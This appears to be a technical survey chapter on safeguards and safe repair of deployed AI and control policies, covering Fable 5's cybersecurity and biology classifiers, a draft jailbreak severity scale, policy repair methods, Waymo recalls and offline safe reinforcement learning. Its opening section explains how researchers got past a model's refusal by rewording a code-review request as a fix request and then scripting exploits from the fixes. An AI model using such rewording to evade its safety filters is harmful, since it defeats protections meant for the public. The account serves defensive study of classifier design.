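On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

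The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, to review the report. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the fixes into scripts that tested them.

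Anthropic argued that the technique exposed no capability unique to its new model. When it gave weaker models the same tasks, several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Moussouris independently described the behaviour as normal defensive work and said in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. Neither argument shows that the filter worked as intended, since it blocked a request in one wording and allowed much the same work in another. But they suggest that this failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

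Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure whether such fixes hold against new variants. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

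Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say by how much. Programmers make such requests all day and attackers are rare, so even a small rise in the false positive rate affects many people. Moussouris had warned in June that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had now happened, and that attackers could use other models.

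### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the threshold for blocking low enough that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, even though this blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives a question about configuring a firewall a score of 0.05, a request to look for bugs in a web form 0.3, and a request to write an exploit 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the exploit request, and an attacker could get past it by disguising that request well enough to lower its score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 would block the disguised request, but it would also block the search for bugs. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only the search for bugs, which was probably harmless anyway.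 Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in this category.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic listed the kinds of requests its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to tell apart. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are prohibited uses. Developing exploits is high-risk. Security professionals do it legitimately, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of these requests as part of a safety margin. Debugging is harmless, so the classifiers block it only by mistake.

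The line between high and low risk therefore depends on what other companies' models can do, whereas a warehouse robot's specification doesn't depend on competitors' robots. A vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find today may be easy for several public models to find in six months, and a request to find it would then move into a lower risk category.

### Grading jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon report was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and invited criticism of it. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

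- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

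A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero scores CJS-0, regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, that technique would presumably score zero as well. The score is a reasonable measure of immediate harm but a poor measure of the state of the filter. The same gap in a classifier might let through something more dangerous once an attacker has explored it further, or once the company puts a stronger model behind it. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a level when several jailbreaks could be combined. The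 score also depends heavily on the choice of comparison tools, and a developer grading its own product has a reason to choose tools that lower it.

### Later changes

Anthropic had been even more cautious about biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Biology is difficult to filter because dangerous and beneficial work can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

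Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company repaired its biology classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, dropped by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how many such requests get through.

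Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop comes from looser rules, which now let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but still don't let it write exploits for them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic and outside testers found no critical jailbreak of the new safeguards. Fable 5.1 again shares its weights with a less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

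## How can an agent's own policy be repaired?

Policy repair modifies an agent's policy to meet a safety requirement while changing its behavior as little as possible, whereas shields and classifiers leave the policy unchanged. Zhou and colleagues start with a vehicle that already has a safety controller and fine-tune the policy on that controller's corrections.

### Learning from a safety controller

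The safety controller works like a shield that checks each action after the policy chooses it. It uses a model of the vehicle's motion to look for a sequence of further actions that would keep the vehicle safe for a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, it allows the policy's action. Otherwise, it intervenes with an action that leaves a safe way to continue.

The two controllers together are safe if the model is right, but a car can weave as control passes back and forth, and the safety controller is slow. In Zhou and colleagues' driving simulator, the policy's neural network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its planning problem. The simulated car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. A car on a road can't pause, as a simulator can, while the safety controller finishes.

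Zhou and colleagues therefore look for new weights θ with which the policy rarely triggers an intervention. If π_θ(x) is the policy's action in state x, and π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) is the action that the vehicle finally carries out, the aim is to minimise

probability that π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) ≠ π_θ(x)

The definition in the paper has an equals sign in place of ≠. Taken literally, it would select the policy that needs the most interventions. This is evidently a typo, because Zhou and colleagues then explain that the safety controller should rarely intervene once the policy is repaired.

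The paper's simplest method, naive repair, lets the two controllers drive together and records each state with the action the car took, including any the safety controller substituted. It then fine-tunes the policy to imitate all the recorded actions and lets the pair drive again with the new policy. It repeats this until a whole batch of runs needs no intervention.

If no run in a batch needs an intervention, that is evidence that the policy is safe, but not proof. One experiment used batches of 20 runs, and with a batch that size, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

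### What interventions cost

The safety controller's substitute actions are safe but may be bad for the task, and a policy that imitates them inherits the loss. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper limit on this loss. They give every step a cost between 0 and 1, and compare the expected total over a run of H steps with and without the safety controller:

extra cost ≤ e₁H + e₂(H − 1) + e₃(H − 1)H/2

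Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the probabilities that a run includes at least one, at least two and at least three interventions. The proof assumes that the original policy was optimal, meaning that no other policy had a lower expected cost.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01. The terms are 10, 1.98 and 49.5, which add up to about 61. Only one run in a hundred has three or more interventions, but these runs contribute most of the total because the last term grows with the square of the run's length. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even a perfect imitation of the safety controller could perform much worse than the original policy.

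But the formula overstates the danger. In this example, the safety controller never acts in 90% of runs, so their cost doesn't change. In the other 10%, the cost can rise by at most 1 per step, or 100 in total, so the average increase across all runs can't exceed 10, however many interventions occur. The assumption that the original policy is optimal is also doubtful for a trained network. If that policy drives badly, an intervention may even improve its performance. Experiments provide better evidence that naive repair harms performance.

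### Staying close to the old policy

Naive repair stops as soon as the policy seems safe. Minimally deviating repair then tries to recover the old behaviour. It slightly adjusts each safe trajectory that naive repair produced, to bring the actions closer to what the original policy would have done in the same states. It measures closeness by the squared difference between the new and old actions, summed over all steps. Each adjusted trajectory must stay within the safe states and obey an approximation of the vehicle's physics.

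Zhou and colleagues fine-tune the policy on these synthetic trajectories, then run naive repair again in case the policy has become unsafe. They repeat the cycle until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

They tested both methods on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. Their original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average. They then added a speed limit for arriving at the top, which the original policy broke. The naively repaired policy took 89.3 steps. The minimally repaired one took 84.9 and obeyed the limit in every run without any intervention.

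The other experiment used a simulated car on a roundabout. Zhou and colleagues had trained its policy on human driving at 8 metres per second, and it drove the roundabout well until they added a frictionless patch, like ice. The car then skidded out of its lane and kept driving outside it. The safety rule required a car that left its lane to return within five seconds. The safety controller had only a simplified model of the car's motion.

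| Version of the policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, with ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original plus safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naively repaired | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally repaired | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The last three versions all satisfied the rule, but the safety controller almost brought the car to a halt, and the naively repaired policy learned to do much the same. The minimally repaired policy kept close to its normal speed.

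Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran both repaired policies again. The naively repaired car cut inwards and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, possibly because it had learned to steer that way at that spot whether or not it was skidding. So the naive repair had introduced a fault on the dry road, where the original policy drove well. The minimally repaired car stayed in its lane.

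These tests are small, covering one roundabout and one icy patch. The method needs access to the policy's weights, a safety controller and a usable model of the physics, and it checks safety only on the runs it samples. The computation can also become very hard when the boundary between safe and unsafe states has a complicated shape.

### Repair with a learned prediction

A robot's owner may have no equations that describe when the robot will hit something. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses a second neural network to predict the danger. The method adjusts the policy's weights to minimise the change in its actions plus a penalty for every predicted safety violation. If any violations remain among the recorded states, it increases the penalty and tries again. The repair is done offline, so the robot doesn't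 have to crash during the process.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that drives between rooms in a hospital. They steered it by joystick for half an hour to collect examples for the policy, then let it wander for three hours to collect data for the collision predictor. They defined a moment as safe if no obstacle was within 0.3 metres. After repair, the robot reached its goal in 98.1% of test runs, up from 68.7%, and was safe at 97.8% of moments, up from 74.4%.

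Majd and colleagues compared this with two safe reinforcement learning methods that started from the same policy. After three hours of practice, robots trained with those methods reached the goal in only 72% to 78% of runs. After 18 to 30 hours, they reached it in 90% to 97% of runs and were safe at more than 99% of moments. Repair was much faster, but the other two methods eventually produced safer robots.

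The repair guarantees safety only for the recorded states, and only according to the predictor. When Majd and colleagues used less accurate predictors, the robot was still safe more than 94% of the time, but it reached its goal less often, because a robot that has learned from false alarms avoids places it could safely cross. It reached its goal in fewer than 90% of runs once the predictor's accuracy fell below 96%.

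They also repaired the policy that controls the ankle angle of a real prosthetic lower leg. The repair had to keep the predictor's estimate of the pressure under the heel below 50 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure stayed below the limit when a person walked with the device, but only one person took part. In situations that were already safe, the policy's errors in predicting the ankle angle rose by 2% to 30% across three versions of the test.

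### Searching for failures

Recorded runs may never include the situation in which a policy fails. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes searching for such situations directly. A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. For the warehouse robot, it might be a particular loading bay from which the robot always clips a rack. The algorithm finds counterexamples, changes the policy to remove them and searches again. It keeps a list of old counterexamples so that later changes don't bring back the same failures.

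Removing a counterexample is hard because the accident may come many steps after the start, and the algorithm would have to simulate a whole run to test each small change to the weights. Boetius and Leue avoid most of this by training a safety critic, a second network that estimates

V(s) = lowest safety score the policy will reach when it starts from s

A score below zero means an accident. If the score is the robot's distance from the nearest rack minus half a metre, and the scores during a run are 2, 0.7, −0.1 and 1, the value of the starting state is −0.1, the lowest of them. The algorithm changes the policy until the critic's estimate of this value is zero or higher for every known counterexample.

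The critic can be wrong too. If it rates a counterexample as safe, the algorithm has no signal to change the policy. Boetius and Leue therefore correct the critic first, so that it gives every known counterexample a negative value, and then update the policy. They repeat both steps until the counterexamples are gone in simulation. They warn that the critic may forget the original policy's failures while it learns about the new policy's. The policy could then return to its original weights, and the repair would never finish. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this.

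The guarantee depends on the search. If the search uses a verifier, a program that always finds a counterexample when one exists, the policy is safe once the algorithm finishes, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to finish. A weaker search can miss failures, so the algorithm may stop while some remain. The formal version also assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the agent can fail harmlessly in a simulator. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, so it isn't clear how large a system the method could handle.

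### Corrections with a proof

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) built verification into the repair and tested the result. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. One cell might cover gaps of 20 to 21 metres to the car ahead and closing speeds of 5 to 5.5 metres per second. The controllers in their experiments learn much like ordinary neural networks but run as logic circuits, so a verifier can work out exactly what they will do in every cell.

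The verifier starts with boxes that contain all the permitted starting states. It then computes new boxes large enough to hold every state the system could reach by the next step. It repeats this until a box touches an unsafe state or no new states appear. In the second case, the controller is safe forever.

If one of the boxes instead includes a collision, ReachECO searches for a different action in the cell just before it. If the car is already too close to stop, no action there will help, so ReachECO goes back one step at a time until it finds an action with a safe continuation. Repairs for two failures may need different actions in the same cell, which can hold only one. A solver therefore searches for a set of actions that prevents all the failures found so far and stays near the original controller. The verifier then checks the changed controller, because the new actions may lead to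 states it hadn't reached before.

The finished repair is a sum:

new action = old action + correction for the current cell

The correction is zero in every cell that ReachECO didn't repair, so the controller behaves exactly as before in those cells. Fine-tuning can't guarantee this, because each weight in an ordinary network affects the network's actions in many states.

Any controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe for the period checked, provided the boxes contain everything the physical system can do. The method always finishes when the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite, but it may report that it found no repair. If it could try every action and its solver had enough time, it would find a repair whenever one could be proved safe using its boxes, but Kresse and colleagues admit that trying every action is usually impractical.

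In the main test, five controllers had to follow a car moving at constant speed without hitting it. ReachECO made all five provably safe. Given only the definition of a collision, it took about 19 seconds and changed the action in roughly 13% of cells. When it was also given the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8%. Fine-tuning with the same information also produced provably safe controllers, but it changed 97% of cells. The repairs raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so the original policies were far from optimal and making them safe did not reduce their performance.

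A second test shows why proofs can matter even when a controller looks safe. Kresse and colleagues ran a simulated car 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behaviour, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The verifier found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a rare failure that the sampled runs missed, or it may have been a false alarm, since the boxes are larger than the set of states the car can reach.

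These tasks all involve only a few variables, such as distance and speed. Looking many steps ahead quickly comes to require a lot of computation, and Kresse and colleagues say handling larger systems is the most important remaining challenge. A robot that steers by camera takes in thousands of numbers at every step, far more than any system they tested.

ReachECO also leaves the original controller intact beneath its corrections, so deleting them restores the unsafe policy, just as switching off a shield would.

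Editing the faulty weights directly would leave no separate fix that could be deleted, but someone has to find those weights first. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), Crayton gave a mid-sized language model the weights of tiny networks that play a repeated game. In 34 of 36 replies, the model correctly listed what a network would do. When Crayton planted a fault in two of a network's 1,218 weights, the model repaired it in only 4 of 18 replies, and it typically changed just one weight. The model had no tools and only one attempt per reply, so this is a weak test of what language models can do. Still, the results suggest that working out how a policy behaves is much easier than working out which weights to change.

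### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has repeatedly had to correct a driving system that was already on public roads. It reports safety defects as recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These recalls usually mean a software update, which Waymo can install itself because it owns the cars. The recall documents describe the faulty behaviour and the timing of the fix, but Waymo doesn't disclose its repair method, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers fine-tuned a network, rewrote a rule or added a check.

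According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly determined that it was blocking the bus. The August update had therefore created the fault, much as naive repair made the simulated car cut inwards on a dry road.

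Between November 5 and November 17, 2025, Waymo installed a fix that prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. On December 10, it filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered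 "No", and the car drove on. A better driving policy might not have prevented this, because the system relied on the worker's mistaken answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The cars therefore kept breaking the rule that the update was supposed to enforce. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA had up to a year to collect later incidents, so the rate may have fallen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

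Other recalls concern roads that a car shouldn't enter. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo didn't have a final remedy yet. In the meantime, it had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, describes the remedy as still under development and notes that Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it was ready. A later version of the public recall notice, also titled *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives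 June 16 as the date Waymo began updating the software to detect and avoid these zones.

The problem came up again in November, when California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One is for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo has reportedly already installed an update for it.

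The other recall, for driving into closed freeway lanes, had no final fix by late November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 such entries and reports that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now. This restriction works like a very coarse shield, because it also prevents freeway trips the cars could have made safely.

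## How can a policy be updated from logged data with a limit on harm?

The repairs in the previous section needed a safety controller, a simulator or a usable model of the environment. Many owners have none of these, but they do have logs of the deployed policy's observations, actions and rewards, and of the harm that followed. Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy from these logs alone, without letting it try out actions during training. The difficulty is predicting what will happen under the new policy from records of the old one.

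### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost signal alongside the reward. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the usual form of the offline problem:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ k and D(π, π_log) ≤ e

Here π is the new policy, π_log is the policy that produced the logs, and k is the highest average harm per run that the owner will accept. D measures how differently the two policies behave. It is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(π(a | s) / π_log(a | s)) over the new policy's actions.

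The distance limit can make the cost limit harder to meet. The original warehouse robot took the unsafe shortcut on 60% of its visits to the junction. Removing the shortcut and rescaling the probabilities of the other two actions gives a divergence of ln 2.5, or about 0.92, at that junction. If the distance limit e is 0.5 there, the new policy must still take the shortcut on at least about 12% of visits. An owner whose policy usually misbehaves in some situation therefore needs a loose distance limit there, or another method.

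The Lagrangian method turns the cost limit into a price. It picks a number λ, zero or higher, and trains the policy to maximise

total reward − λ × (total cost − k)

The method raises the penalty weight λ when the policy exceeds the limit on harm and lowers it when the policy stays below the limit. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, λ keeps rising until the policy complies.

Suppose a delivery earns 6 points by the safe route and 10 by the shortcut, one shortcut in ten ends in a near miss, and the owner accepts 0.02 near misses per delivery. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on one delivery in five. But when λ is 30, the shortcut is worth 10 − 30 × 0.1 = 7 points, so the robot always takes it and has five times as many near misses as the owner accepts. When λ is 50, the shortcut is worth 5 points and the robot never takes it. The two routes tie only when λ is 40, so λ can oscillate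 around 40 while the policy switches between always and never taking the shortcut. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or diverge, or produce policies so cautious that they earn almost nothing.

### Actions that the logs don't contain

Both the reward and the cost in these formulas are estimates, usually from critics, which are networks that predict the long-run result of an action. A critic produces an estimate for any action, including actions that aren't in the logs, where no data can correct its errors. Training searches for the action with the best estimate, which is often the one whose estimate errs most in its favour. For example, if a robot's logs contain only speeds up to 1 metre per second, the critic may extrapolate that 3 metres per second earns three times as much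 reward and is just as safe. An ordinary learner would try the higher speed, crash and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't because it has only the logs.

In their method, FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues train the critics using only logged actions, so the critics never have to rate an untried one. They also train two critics to estimate danger and use the higher estimate. During training, they penalise the policy for moving away from the logged action. They train it to increase reward in states that still seem to allow a safe continuation, and only to reduce danger in the others, so they don't need a λ to balance the two aims.

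At run time, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those that the danger critic rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If it discards them all, it takes the one rated least dangerous. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, since the critic can be wrong.

The same idea works for a safety filter. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a barrier function from logs and lowers its score for unfamiliar states, even harmless ones. The filter then steers the system away from states where its scores are unreliable.

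Chemingui and colleagues keep the Lagrangian penalty but restrict its weight, λ, to a few fixed values, usually five. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, picks a value, the policy trains with it for ten steps, and the algorithm picks again. Their method, O3SRL, therefore avoids estimating the current policy's harm from old logs, which is prone to large errors. Their convergence proof covers an average of all the policies produced during training, but the version they tested keeps only the last one.

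They compared O3SRL with eight other methods on eight simulated tasks under a tight cost limit. The table shows four of the tasks. BEAR-Lag is a Lagrangian method, and FISOR first estimates which states still allow a safe continuation. Costs are multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds it. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the worst reference score for the task and 1 is the best.

| Task | BEAR-Lag: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost | O3SRL: reward, cost |
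|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.53, 18.60 | 0.09, 1.28 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| Drone, run | −0.21, 14.85 | 0.31, 2.52 | 0.32, 0.68 |
| Ant, run | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.14 |
| Ball, circle | 0.85, 10.92 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.06 |

O3SRL was the only method that stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. BEAR-Lag exceeded it on seven, and on the eighth, the ant's run, it earned almost no reward.

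An owner deploys one policy, but each figure is an average over three trained policies, which can hide a bad one. On the drone's run, O3SRL's average cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two of the policies must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about twice the limit.

Results for the same method also vary between research groups. FISOR exceeded the harm limit on two tasks in Chemingui and colleagues' tests, but stayed within the same limit on the same tasks when Keswani and colleagues ran it. In Keswani and colleagues' comparison of 26 tasks, only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned a higher average reward than FISOR in two of the three groups of tasks (0.47 against 0.33, and 0.54 against 0.39) and about the same in the third.

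The logs in these benchmarks contain plenty of accidents to learn from. Real logs may contain very few, for instance because an operator stops the robot whenever it gets close to a collision. The last recorded state then looks safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all the violations from the logs of 17 simulated tasks. FISOR, trained on the remaining data, was safe on none of the tasks, and its average cost was 10.7 times the limit.

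Their remedy, PROCO, adds simulated accidents to the data. It learns a model of the environment from the logs, uses a language model to turn a written safety rule into a deliberately cautious cost function, and simulates what might have happened after each logged state. With these examples, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the language model's cost function, so an owner with no recorded accidents could not run that check.

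### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Safe policy improvement offers a weaker guarantee, which is that the new policy will, with high probability, perform at most slightly worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) gives a simple method for this. If the logs contain an action in a given state fewer than N times, the new policy keeps that action's old probability. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to whichever action has the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times.

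Suppose the warehouse logs cover 1,000 visits to the junction, with 600 shortcuts, 300 safe routes and 100 waits, and N is 200. Waiting keeps its probability of 0.1. If the safe route has a higher estimated value than the shortcut after the owner accounts for near misses, the safe route gets the remaining 0.9. A larger N strengthens the guarantee but leaves less of the policy open to improvement.

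*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp cut-off with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. This allowed larger improvements in the paper's experiments while keeping a guarantee. Sometimes nobody can write down the old policy because people made the decisions. For that case, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the policy from the logs and proves that a guarantee relative to the true old policy still holds.

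This approach preserves rare actions, which may be the unsafe ones the owner is trying to remove. If the robot reversed into the forklift lane on three of the 1,000 visits, the new policy would keep doing so at the same rate.

### Testing a candidate before release

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, let the user state directly what counts as harm and how sure the algorithm must be of avoiding it. The algorithm has to satisfy

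P(g(new policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g can be the harm a policy causes minus the amount the user accepts. With δ at 0.05, an algorithm given many different random datasets would return an unacceptable policy for at most 5% of them. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". That answer counts as safe in the mathematics, on the assumption that the owner can fall back on an acceptable policy. If the old policy is itself unsafe, the owner still has to shield it or switch it off.

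The division matters because some candidates in a large search will look safe by luck. Suppose an algorithm tries 1,000 policies, each of which breaks the safety rule in 5% of episodes, and checks each on a separate set of 100 episodes. About six of them would show no violations. A test on new data would catch most of these, but only if the owner doesn't keep adjusting the candidate and retesting it on the same data.

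Suppose a candidate now completes 2,000 independent test episodes without a violation. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measurement between 0 and 1, gives this upper bound at 95% confidence:

observed rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)) = 0 + 0.027

So the true violation rate could be as high as 2.7%. The exact binomial bound makes use of the fact that an episode either contains a violation or doesn't. It finds the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

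(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0015

The binomial bound is about 0.15%. If the owner's limit is 1%, the candidate passes with this bound but fails with Hoeffding's inequality on the same data. Certifying a 1% limit from a clean record would take about 15,000 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with a few hundred with the binomial bound.

Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the observed average. The test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for rare accidents. If the record contains no accidents, the standard deviation is zero and the test gives an absurd upper bound of 0%.

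Strict tests also reject good policies. If the limit is 0.15%, a candidate must complete all 2,000 episodes without a violation. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% is within that limit but would pass only about 14% of the time.

These numbers assume that the test episodes come from the new policy. If the owner has only the old policy's logs, each logged action needs a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the new policy takes the safe route with probability 0.9, where the old one took it with probability 0.3. Every logged accident on that route counts three times, and Hoeffding's bound for a clean record grows from 2.7% to 8.2%. The weights multiply over an episode, so after ten such choices a single episode can have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the bound useless. Logs therefore work best for testing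 short episodes or small changes to the policy.

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes, where each episode was one day. Across 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm found improvements with three to six months of data.

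### The same test for a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to language models under the name HC-RLHF. The method uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which predicts how harmful it is. Fine-tuning then maximises predicted helpfulness while keeping predicted harm a margin below a limit, because a candidate that only just meets the limit in training would probably fail the final test. That test calculates an upper bound on the average harm score of answers on held-out data. It uses the t-test, which is more reasonable here because the scores vary continuously.

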